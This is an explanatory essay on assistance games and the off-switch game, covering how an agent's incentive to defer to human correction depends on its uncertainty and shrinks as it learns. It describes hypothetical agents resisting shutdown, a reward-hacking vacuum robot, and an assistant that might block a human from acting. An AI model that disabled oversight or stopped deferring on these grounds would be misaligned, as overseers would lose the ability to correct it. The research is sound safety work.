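# Does Reward Uncertainty in Assistance Games Keep Value Questions Open?

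## Assistance games and the off-switch result

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI agent that works for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. The agent and the human share one reward, a number that measures how well things go for the human, but at the start only the human knows how actions translate into that number. The agent has to learn this by watching the human, asking, or trying something and seeing how the human responds. AI safety researchers took an interest in the model because such an agent's own calculations give it a reason to accept correction. They disagree about whether that reason lasts as the agent learns. If it does, assistance may be a lasting way to leave questions of value to people, but otherwise it may be a slower route to a machine that acts on its own fixed estimate of what people value.

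### Why a fixed objective is a problem

Much of AI research takes the objective for granted. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or action, and the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest total score. But people are poor at writing such rules. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that anyone who uses a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The paper also gives the textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, and so earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

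A person who saw this would try to switch the robot off. But a robot that is off earns no more reward, so a robot able to plan ahead has a reason to keep people from reaching the switch, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Stuart Russell, one of the four Berkeley computer scientists who wrote the paper, has explained this by saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose an agent is certain that an action is worth 10 and expects the human to stop it one time in twenty, for reasons unrelated to the action's worth. Acting at once is worth 10 and waiting for permission is worth 9.5, so the agent does not wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the general form. If the action is worth U and the human allows it with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth pU. This is never more than the better of acting (U) and switching off (0),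 and equals it only in special cases. Waiting can be the best choice only if the human's decision carries information about U that the agent lacks.

### The parts of an assistance game

The model's 2016 name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), comes from an older technique. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function a person seems to be pursuing from their behaviour. Used naively, it might lead a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning to seek coffee for itself. A CIRL agent would try to get the person coffee, because its objective is always the human's reward. Learning only improves its estimate of that reward.

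The formal definition has these parts:

- a set of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the agent, which need not be the same;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters, each written θ, and a reward function that turns a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ into a number;
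- a prior, which is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ together;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from the prior, and θ stays fixed from then on. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. They then receive the same reward, but the agent does not see its value. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

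θ can stand for something very small or very large. In the CIRL paper's own example it is one number, the weight that a person puts on paperclips as against staples. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which extends the method to bigger problems, suggests that in a coding task θ could be the set of tests that a program ought to pass, and its own test environment has about 10^400 possible values of θ. Most earlier experiments had around ten or fewer.

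*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) explored the idea of an assistance game before it had that name. It described a "hidden-goal" problem, in which an assistant sees everything a user does but not the goal behind it. In one test case, a computer user looked through folders for the right place to open or save a file while the assistant guessed the destination and offered shortcuts. As in CIRL, the assistant and user had the same objective. But Fern and colleagues modelled the user as a fixed pattern of behaviour, not necessarily a good one, whereas the human in CIRL is a second player who can adapt to the agent.

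This gives the human a reason to teach the agent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that both players know the prior, so either can work out what the agent believes at any point under a given human strategy. The human can therefore choose an action partly for its effect on that belief.

In the paperclip example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the agent watches. The agent then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. She would get the most from her own turn, 1.02, by making two staples, but the agent would infer a general preference for staples and make 90 of them. If she makes one of each, she gets 1.00 from her own turn and the agent makes 50 of each. Russell's slides for a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), give total rewards of 46.92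 for the two staples and 51.00 for the mixed pair. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn to give the agent information worth about 4. Her incentive to teach and the agent's incentive to learn both follow from the shared reward, so neither has to be programmed in. The same slides list asking questions, asking permission, deferring and allowing the off-switch among the things the agent does.

### How the agent learns, and what it does when it cannot

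The agent learns about θ from the human's actions using Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each candidate value of θ. When the human acts, the agent works out how likely that action would have been under each candidate, multiplies each starting probability by that likelihood, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. These revised probabilities, called the posterior, become the starting probabilities for the next observation.

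An agent might start with two candidate rewards, "prefers staples" and "prefers paperclips", each with probability one half, and assume that a person makes the item they prefer nine times in ten. After seeing the person make one staple, the agent gives "prefers staples" a probability of 0.9. After a second, the probability is almost 0.99. Ramachandran and Amir used a more detailed version of this calculation in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the likelihood of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value under the candidate reward. A single parameter sets how confident the learner is that the person chooses well.

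Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every assistance game has an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the present state and the agent's current belief about θ, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief.

Uncertainty about θ does not by itself make an agent cautious. If the agent cannot learn more about its reward, it should behave exactly as if it were certain that the true reward function is the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir prove this by showing that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. The policy determines how often the agent is expected to visit each state, with later visits counting for less, and its value is the sum of those visits multiplied by each state's reward. Averaging that value over the candidate reward functions therefore gives the same number as computing it once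 with the average reward, so the same policy maximizes both.

The CIRL paper applies this to the stage of the paperclip game in which the agent works alone. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below one third. An agent that starts out considering all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely will, after seeing two staples, consider all values from 0 to one third equally likely. The mean is one sixth, so the agent makes 90 staples, as it would if it knew that θ was one sixth. It is still unsure about θ, but its uncertainty no longer affects what it does.

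### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is the smallest assistance game in which the agent can both learn about the reward and act. The agent is considering one action, a, which would give the human a reward of U. The human knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it, so U plays the role of θ. The agent moves first and has three options. It can do a immediately, which covers any way of bypassing human oversight, such as disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, for a reward of 0. Or it can propose a and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

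| Agent's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a and wait | 0 | U |
| Do a at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected reward from proposing and waiting, minus the expected reward from the better of the other two moves. All expectations use the agent's own beliefs at the moment of choice.

Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes a rational human, meaning one who lets the action a proceed exactly when U is zero or more. Δ is then never negative, so waiting is at least as good as anything else the agent could do. If the agent gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is greater than zero and waiting is better than any alternative.

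The proof needs little more than the table. When U is positive, the human lets the action go ahead and waiting brings U, the same as acting at once. When U is negative, she presses the switch and waiting brings 0, where acting at once would have brought a loss. Compared with acting, then, the advantage of waiting is the expected loss that the human prevents. Compared with switching off, the advantage is the expected gain that would otherwise go to waste. Δ is the smaller of the two:

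Δ = min { E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }

Here E[U | U > 0] is the average value of U when U is positive, and Pr is the agent's probability. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive as long as the agent thinks the action might help and might also harm.

Under the theorem, the agent also has no reason to switch itself off as a precaution. An agent that shut down whenever it was unsure would be safe but of little use. In this model, proposing an action is better because the human can still approve it.

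Russell illustrated the result with an example in *Human Compatible* (2019), and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through the numbers. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. The average is 10, so if the only choices are to book or to do nothing, Rob should book. But Rob can also ask Alice. There is a 60% chance that the booking is worth something positive to her, in which case she approves, and its average worth in those cases is 30. In the other 40% of cases she refuses and the reward is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The formula gives the same figure, since Alice's refusal prevents an average loss of 20 in 40% of cases, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

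If Rob cannot ask Alice, the result about averages applies again, and Rob books the hotel just like an assistant that is certain the booking is worth 10. The two assistants differ in that only the uncertain one expects to gain from Alice's answer.

Rob can have reason to ask even when he is fairly confident. Neth also considers a range from −10 to 90, where Rob is 90% confident that Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Δ has dropped from 8 to 0.5 but still favors asking. In general, Δ goes to zero as the agent's uncertainty does. If the whole range lay above zero, Δ would be exactly zero and Rob would have no preference between asking and booking.

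The theorem is mathematically sound, but it is unclear how far it generalizes, because the game has one round, one proposed action and a human who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deliberately simple model that represents many complicated situations, and they expect the link between uncertainty and deference to hold in richer settings. The one-round proof cannot settle that conjecture.

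### Free information and its conditions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to a theorem from decision theory. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, although Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. The theorem concerns someone who can either choose now or run a free experiment first. By that person's own present estimate, running the experiment is never worse, and it is better if there is any chance the result will change the choice.

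Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for every possible result of the experiment, while someone who waits can pick the best act for each result. Waiting has at least as high an expected value, because someone who waits can still choose the same act whatever the result. The expected values are equal only when one act is best whatever the result, or when the result is already certain. In the hotel example, Rob must make the same booking decision whatever Alice wants if he doesn't ask her, but if he asks, he can book only if she wants it.

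Skyrms also makes the theorem's assumptions explicit. Running the experiment must not itself reduce the chooser's utility. It must also not change the facts being investigated or the options available afterwards. He illustrates this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry. The chooser must maximise expected utility in the standard way, and must be certain that they will revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then pick the best act.

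None of this holds automatically for an AI agent. Questions take up people's time, and in Neth's second hotel case the agent does better to book without asking if being asked lowers Alice's utility by more than 0.5. Neth also notes that the proposal itself might change what Alice wants. His main objection is that an agent can sometimes do best, by its own standards, by turning down free information. This can happen if its decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or lets it hold a range of probabilities where it lacks the evidence for a single figure. It can also happen to an ordinary maximiser of expected utility that doubts whether it will update correctly. Such doubt would be reasonable, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction.

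Neth is right that the guarantee fails under these conditions. His argument shows that such an agent should refuse to learn in some situations, but not that those situations are common. In the first hotel case, where asking is worth 8 more than booking, a slight chance of faulty updating would be unlikely to change the decision.

The analogy with Good's theorem is also loose, because in Good's setting the person who gets the information makes the choice, while in the off-switch game the agent hands the choice to a human. If the human is rational, the result is the same, because she does exactly what the agent would do if it knew U. If she makes mistakes, or the agent mishears her, an agent that values information may still have reason not to defer to her.

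In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem may be false, and that the sound advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. On their view, looking at the evidence before acting is rational only when it is a way of doing that. Deferring in the off-switch game fits this advice well, because the agent need never form a better opinion of U as long as what happens next depends on whether U is positive.

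An agent may lose that dependence on the human's answer over time. The off-switch game ends after a single decision, but an assistant in use would meet the same person repeatedly and have less to learn after each answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end the CIRL paper by calling for "machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". A machine that had fully converged would be as sure of the human's reward as the vacuum robot was of its own, and in the off-switch game it would have no strict reason to wait for permission. Whether assistance keeps value questions open therefore depends on how long the agent has a reason to defer, and on whether it has reached the right purpose by the time that reason is gone.

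## What an assistance game settles in advance and what it leaves open

A question about what someone values, such as how much they care about paperclips compared with staples, can be open in three senses. It is open in belief while the agent still assigns significant probability to more than one answer. It is open in conduct while the agent's actions still depend on what the human will say. It is open to revision while people can still change the candidate answers or the agent's rule for learning from people.

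The off-switch theorem shows that doubt about an action's worth gives an agent a reason to let the human decide. This reason applies only when the agent can get an answer. When Rob cannot reach Alice about the hotel, he goes by the average and books it, acting as if the question were settled even though he is still unsure what she wants.

An agent can be open in conduct, leaving choices to the human, without any uncertainty about reward. A lift goes to whichever floor the passenger selects without estimating where she would like to be, and an agent built simply to obey works the same way. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes a more elaborate example. Its assistant never estimates what the human wants, but tries to increase her empowerment, meaning the influence her actions have on what happens. The method works in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It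 leaves the human to choose the outcome, although its designers have decided on her behalf that more influence is better.

A question can also be open only in the sense that its answer can be revised. The dirt-dumping vacuum robot is certain of its objective and ignores its owner, but if engineers can rewrite its reward function, people can still decide what it should do.

### What the designer decides before play

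An assistance game starts with a true θ, drawn once and then fixed. A fixed θ can still be a conditional rule, such as wanting coffee in the morning and tea after lunch. But some value of θ is correct from the first move, so whatever the human says later is evidence about that value and cannot be a decision that makes it correct. Some critics doubt that people have a fixed θ.

The designer also assumes that the human knows θ. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out that most work on learning preferences assumes people act more or less optimally on preferences they already have. They add that this assumption can fail when people are still learning what they want. Usually θ is also the only thing one player can see and the other cannot. According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), earlier analyses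 assumed that the human and the assistant both see the whole state of the world.

An assistance game also fixes in advance the candidate values of θ and their starting probabilities. Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplying them, so a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the human does. The starting probabilities can also favour one answer to a question of value. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, proposes that a robot could form its first estimate of what people want from the way they have left their surroundings. If a fragile vase is still standing on a table, someone probably prefers it unbroken. He warns of a "status quo bias", since a reward inferred this way will tend to favour the world exactly as it is. He therefore proposes using the inferred reward only as a prior, which the robot updates as it interacts with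 people.

Finally, the designer chooses the agent's model of the human, and the same behaviour can support different conclusions under different models. On TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Rohin Shah gave the example of a robot that observes how the world distributes food and assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they mostly choose what serves their goals. Because foreign aid is a small part of Western countries' budgets, the robot might conclude that these countries care about feeding their own citizens but care only a little about feeding anyone else. Shah said that this was maybe not what we wanted the robot to learn, but that it was in some sense accurate if we go by what those countries do rather than what they say. A model that treated small aid budgets as a failure to live up to real values would lead the robot to a different conclusion, so choosing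 the model is already a large part of deciding what these countries value.

The human has no move in the game that changes any of these choices.

### One policy for every possible answer

A standard way to solve an assistance game is to turn it into a problem for the agent alone. Suppose the human follows a known strategy, which gives a probability for each thing she might do in each state under each value of θ. The agent can then treat her as part of its surroundings:

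1. The full state of the agent's world is the ordinary state together with θ. The agent sees the ordinary state but not θ.
2. The agent acts. The human acts too, with probabilities that depend on θ, and the two actions determine the next state.
3. The agent observes the new state and the human's action, updates its probabilities for θ, and acts again.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that acts without seeing everything relevant. *AssistanceZero* credits the proof of this equivalence to Rohin Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that the reduction also works for the full game, in which the human adapts to the agent.

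The solution to a POMDP is a policy, which gives an action (or a set of probabilities over actions) for every history the agent could encounter. The best policy π_R against a human strategy π_H maximises

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ]

Here s_t is the state at step t, the two a's are the human's and the agent's actions, R is the shared reward and γ is the discount factor. The expectation covers every θ in the prior.

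One of Shah's examples illustrates such a policy. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The best plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her, and add the filling she names. Suppose each filling is equally likely, the right pie gives a reward of 1, a wrong one gives 0, and asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1. Guessing then has an expected reward of 0.33, and asking has 0.9. The robot can work all this out before Alice comes home, including what it will do after each of her three possible replies.

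Twenty yes-or-no answers make more than a million possible histories, and the policy has an action for each. Nobody has to write out these actions, because the prior, the model of the human, the reward function and the rules of the environment together imply them. In a simple enough game, the list is short. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), which studies a repeated version, defines the assistant's policy as a map from each possible human action to an assistant action.

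This can be seen as a procedure for leaving decisions to people. The robot's policy contains three branches, and Alice chooses the filling by picking one. Similarly, legislators who write an election law settle in advance what follows from every possible vote count, but nobody would say they chose the winner.

The game can also be read as having a fixed objective. The agent maximises one quantity, the expected reward under the designer's prior, and treats the human's answers as evidence, like readings from an instrument. Nothing in the POMDP marks her as an authority. The designer's prior and assumptions about her accuracy determine how many answers it takes to change the agent's estimate. Suppose the designer gives a 99% prior probability to "prefers staples" and 1% to "prefers paperclips", and assumes that each answer is independently right nine times in ten. If she says that she prefers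 paperclips, the agent's probability for paperclips rises to about 8%. If she says it again, it rises to 45%, and a third time, to 88%. If the prior for paperclips had been one in a million, she would have needed to say it seven times before the probability passed 50%.

Both descriptions are accurate, and they use different senses of openness. An assistance game is like an election in how it is conducted, as long as the human's answers can change the result. But a country can amend its election law, often with the voters' involvement, and an assistance game has no equivalent. A designer could build a larger game in which the human may propose new candidates or a new learning rule. The agent would still need a prior over those proposals and a rule for interpreting them, and the human could not change these from inside the larger game either.

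### Learning a reward first, or assisting throughout

Assistance games were partly a response to a cruder plan. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the naive version, which was to take a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, use inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward function for human values, and train an AI to maximise it. People would provide input only once, through the database.

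Shah and colleagues compared this two-stage approach, which they call reward learning, with assistance. Shah explained on TalkRL that a reward-learning system has separate modules for working out what people want and for acting on the result. An assistant does both in one module, so it learns about θ only because it expects the knowledge to help it act.

The pie illustrates the first benefit Shah and colleagues found in combining the two. Asking Alice about the filling is one step in a plan that also includes making the crust, and a system that had to finish learning before it acted could not express that plan. An assistant can also limit itself to questions that matter. Shah imagined a reward-learning household robot that asks its owner when she likes to eat, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three answers are part of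 her reward function, so a module that only learns that function has reason to ask about them all. An assistant can predict that the aliens will probably never arrive, and put off that question until their arrival looks likely. It can also learn from people as they go about their day. If it sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl at once, whereas a reward-learning system would have to watch the whole job and help the next time.

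The two approaches coincide when assistance is two-phase and communicative, as the paper defines those terms. Roughly, this means that the human and the agent communicate first, and the agent then acts with no further chance to ask. In the second phase, the agent maximises expected reward under whatever probabilities it ended up with, as Rob does when he cannot reach Alice. The agent may still be uncertain about a value question in that phase, but it no longer acts to resolve that uncertainty.

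Assistance and reward learning therefore differ largely in timing. The human's answers can matter for longer in assistance, and how much longer depends on whether the agent still expects to gain from them. The Martian example also suggests that an assistant's remaining doubts will often be about things it does not expect to affect its plans, since it has reason to resolve the others. So an agent could truthfully report great uncertainty about human values without having any that would make it stop and ask.

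Shah said the paper is about what an optimal agent would do, not how to train one. Human feedback, such as judgements of which of two behaviours is better, could produce a system of either kind.

### An assistant in Minecraft

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley, for example, trained the assistant in *AssistanceZero* to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each location holds one of ten block types, including air. θ is the finished house, which the human can see and the assistant cannot. The pair earns a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each incorrect one. The assistant can help with some jobs, like digging a foundation, while knowing little about the house, but it needs to know a lot to help with the decorations.

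Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts an agent's behaviour towards whatever has earned more reward. It did badly because the easiest lesson for the assistant early in training was that its blocks were usually wrong, so it ended up building little or nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they note that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting so that it could place the blocks itself. The safety argument for assistance depends on the human and the assistant sharing the same reward, and even a small change to the reward made for practical reasons can undo it.

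The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. A neural network takes the history so far and outputs a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house, a prediction of the human's next action, an estimate of future reward, and a suggested action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, uses these outputs to simulate possible futures and choose a move. With one simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO version, and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

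The simulated human determines how the assistant learns to interpret people's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models with recordings of five people. The people finished 25% of a house in three minutes. Models that only maximised reward finished about 80%, and models that only imitated the people finished around 9%. The model they chose combines imitation with planning and finished 26%.

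They then used it to compare three ways of training an assistant. One was pretraining, in which a network learns to predict human building actions much as a language model learns to predict text. Another added fine-tuning on recordings of an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
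| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues compared assistance only with the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind most chatbots. They left out full RLHF because it is hard to judge a Minecraft move in isolation, so these results do not show that assistance beats RLHF.

In a study with real players, each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were done in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human. Participants rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections.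 When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it often inferred the mistake and removed the other wrong blocks.

The corrections are good evidence that this assistant is open in conduct, since what it builds next depends on what the player does. It is also open in belief, because it works from probabilities about the house. But those probabilities come from a trained network rather than an exact use of Bayes' rule. The network tended to fit the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to add a training penalty to counter this. An assistant of this kind could lose its uncertainty through a training fault as well as by learning what the player wants.

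The player cannot revise the goal, θ, during the game. If she decides halfway through that she would prefer a garden, or likes one of the assistant's mistakes better than the original design, the scoring still counts the original design as right. The researchers could change the scoring and retrain the assistant, but only outside the game. The study also gave the player a house to build, so that she knew θ. It therefore tests how well an assistant can find out something a person already knows, whereas people don't already know the answers to many questions of value.

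Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models. Chat messages would be the actions, θ would come from a large collection of written task descriptions, one language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect such an assistant to ask more clarifying questions and to have less to gain from deception, because the judge would know the real task. This is plausible for coding. For contested questions of value, though, the designers would have to choose the list of possible goals, the simulated human and the judge, and those choices would settle a good deal before any real user was involved.

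### Certainty after one move

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a July 2026 paper by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton, shows how much the agent's model of the human can matter. In it, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, and either player can place either one.

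Suppose the human wants A, and the robot assumes that she works towards her goal without considering what it will infer. She places a block at the side. Under the robot's assumption, she would always do this if she wanted A and half the time if she wanted B, so the robot updates its starting probability b for A to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, the updated probability is one third. The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it puts its block on top, which completes B. If she had placed her block on top, the robot would have completed B by putting its own at the side. Whenever b is below one third, no move she makes will lead to A.

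The robot in this case is still unsure, and its move depends on the human's, but her move affects only how the robot gets to B. An agent is open in conduct about a question of value only if the human's behaviour can change how that question is answered, not just the agent's next step.

Lazarski and Fisac remove the problem by having the robot assume that the human is trying to teach it. A human who wants B loses nothing by placing her block on top, so she can leave the side placement free to mean A. A robot that assumes this becomes certain of A after seeing one block at the side, however unlikely A was at the start, provided its probability was not zero. They prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies in any game where each goal has its own signals and the human can signal without losing reward.

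The proof assumes that both players know the prior, the candidate goals and the rewards, and that they independently arrive at the same code linking moves to goals. The human must also be almost perfectly rational, because the right signal can have only a tiny advantage over the others. Since no two goals can share a signal, she needs at least as many possible moves as there are goals. This is easy with two shapes, but the Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and 10^400 houses, so no single action could identify the house.

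Lazarski and Fisac call their robot corrigible because the human can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed beforehand. In AI safety, the word usually means something stronger, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown even when the agent's own estimate favors resisting. Their analysis leaves out moves that make little sense under either goal shape, such as placing a block far from the others, although a person who wanted neither shape might well make such a move. They remark that a robot seeing this would typically lose confidence and choose not to act, but they don't include that response in the model.

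They also acknowledge earlier doubts about robots that assume people are teaching them, since the assumption may be false. They reply that such a robot responds more to human behaviour than the alternative does, whether or not its model is accurate. In the block example, this is true of the first move. But if the robot assumes the human is perfectly rational, its probability for the goal she signals reaches exactly one, and Bayes' rule cannot lower it after that. If she placed the block by mistake, or had never worked out the code, she would need someone to reprogram the robot.

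## How the incentive to defer shrinks as the agent learns

The block-building robot can become certain of its goal after a single move. Most agents would learn more slowly, and the off-switch game can be used to calculate how their incentive to defer, Δ, changes as they learn. With a rational human, Δ stays above zero while the agent is unsure whether its action would help or harm. The paper's second theorem shows how large Δ is for a given level of uncertainty.

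### The size of the incentive

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues now assume that the agent's belief about U, the action's worth to the human, is a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its mean, μ, is the agent's best estimate of U, and its standard deviation, σ, measures how unsure the agent is. They describe the human by a function π(U), the probability that she allows an action worth U. Theorem 2 is then

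Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

C stands for a correction, in which the human overrules the agent's best guess. If μ is positive, the agent's best guess is to act, so she corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, she corrects it by letting the action go ahead. The quantity |μ| Pr(C) is the expected loss from corrections if they were unrelated to U, as when lightning happens to cut the power.

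The term σ² E[π′(U)] offsets that loss. The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action that is slightly better for her, so its average roughly measures how well her decisions follow her interests. This average is multiplied by the agent's variance, σ², so her judgement counts for more when the agent knows less.

If the agent waits, it gets U when the human allows the action and 0 when she stops it, so the expected value of waiting is E[U × π(U)]. For a normal distribution, a standard identity splits this into μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. The expected value of acting on the best guess is μ or 0, whichever is larger, and subtracting it from the value of waiting gives the theorem.

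For a rational human, π jumps from 0 to 1 where U is zero, and all of its slope is at that point. The average slope is the height of the agent's bell curve at zero, φ(μ/σ)/σ, where φ is the density of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of a correction is the area under the agent's curve on the far side of zero from its mean. This is Φ(−|μ|/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that the same standard distribution gives a value below x. The theorem becomes

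Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

If μ and σ are both 1, the human will press the switch with a probability of 16%. Pressing it at random at that rate would lower expected utility by 0.159, but σφ(μ/σ) is 0.242, so Δ is 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083. This equals the expected loss she prevents, which is the simpler formula for Δ in the first theorem.

The next table repeats the calculation for a mean of 1 and smaller values of σ. Its figures are calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper. The other worked examples below are also calculated from the formula unless the text credits a source.

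| σ | Chance that the action does harm | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

The first halving of σ divides Δ by about 5, the next by about 20, and the last by more than 2,000. Δ also falls as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. When σ is 2, Δ is 0.80 for a mean of 0 and 0.06 for a mean of 3.

Learning lowers Δ on average. A rational human will make the right decision whatever the agent has learned, so the agent's expected reward from waiting stays the same on average, while its best guess tends to improve. A surprising observation can still raise Δ. Suppose the agent's estimate is 3 with σ at 2, and it then gets a reading of −1 from a source as uncertain as its own belief. The mean drops to 1 and σ to 1.41, and Δ rises from 0.06 to 0.20.

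Even so, the shrinking incentive does not by itself change what the agent does, because every value of Δ in the table is positive and waiting is still the best choice. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for a robot that receives a long series of orders and can follow or ignore each one. If the human is rational, the best possible robot follows every order, however much it has learned about her.

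By Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper, waiting is optimal for an agent already certain of U if and only if the human is rational. Even then, the agent is indifferent between waiting and its best alternative. A designer could program the agent to wait when the options tie, but any small reason not to wait, such as a slight chance that the human would stop a good action by mistake, would break the tie. Human error can also make Δ negative while the agent is still unsure, and the utility lost by asking can end deference even when the human never makes a mistake.

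### When asking has a price

Suppose each request for permission takes up human time worth 0.01 in the same units as U. The agent now asks only while Δ is above 0.01. Suppose also that σ starts at 2 and that the agent, by watching the human, gets noisy readings of the action's worth, each with a standard deviation of 2. After n readings, σ is 2/√(n + 1). The mean would change in practice, but for simplicity we keep it at 1.

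After ten readings Δ is 0.012 and the agent still asks. After eleven it is just under 0.01 and the agent acts without asking, although the action still has a 4% chance of doing harm. The table gives the same calculation for a higher and a lower fee.

| Fee for asking | Readings before the agent stops asking | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 23 | 0.7% |

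The agent stops asking because the expected loss from acting without asking is slightly less than the fee. The action is harmful in 4% of cases, and the average harm in those cases is about 0.23. If the possible harm were much larger, the agent would go on asking. Suppose it believes that an action is worth 2 with a probability of 99.9% and −1,000 with a probability of 0.1%. The human's veto then prevents an expected loss of 1, a hundred times the fee of 0.01. The agent therefore tends to stop asking about minor harms before it stops asking about disasters, as long as it assigns disasters a realistic probability.

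An answer can also be useful more than once. If the agent expects to repeat an action a hundred times, and one answer would settle the matter every time, that answer can be worth a hundred times Δ. The agent would then ask despite the fee, even after eleven readings. But if it knows that the human is rational, it can infer from her approval that U is not negative. Δ for that action then becomes exactly zero, and the agent has no reason to ask about it again, however many repetitions remain.

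The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes large language model agents that follow a similar rule. They ask a question only when the information they expect to gain justifies the interaction. Like Shah's household robot, they prioritize the questions that matter for their decisions.

Most people would want the fee to affect what the agent does. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would be almost useless. A robot that takes its owner's time into account does best by acting alone when it is fairly sure, and it can still stop when told to.

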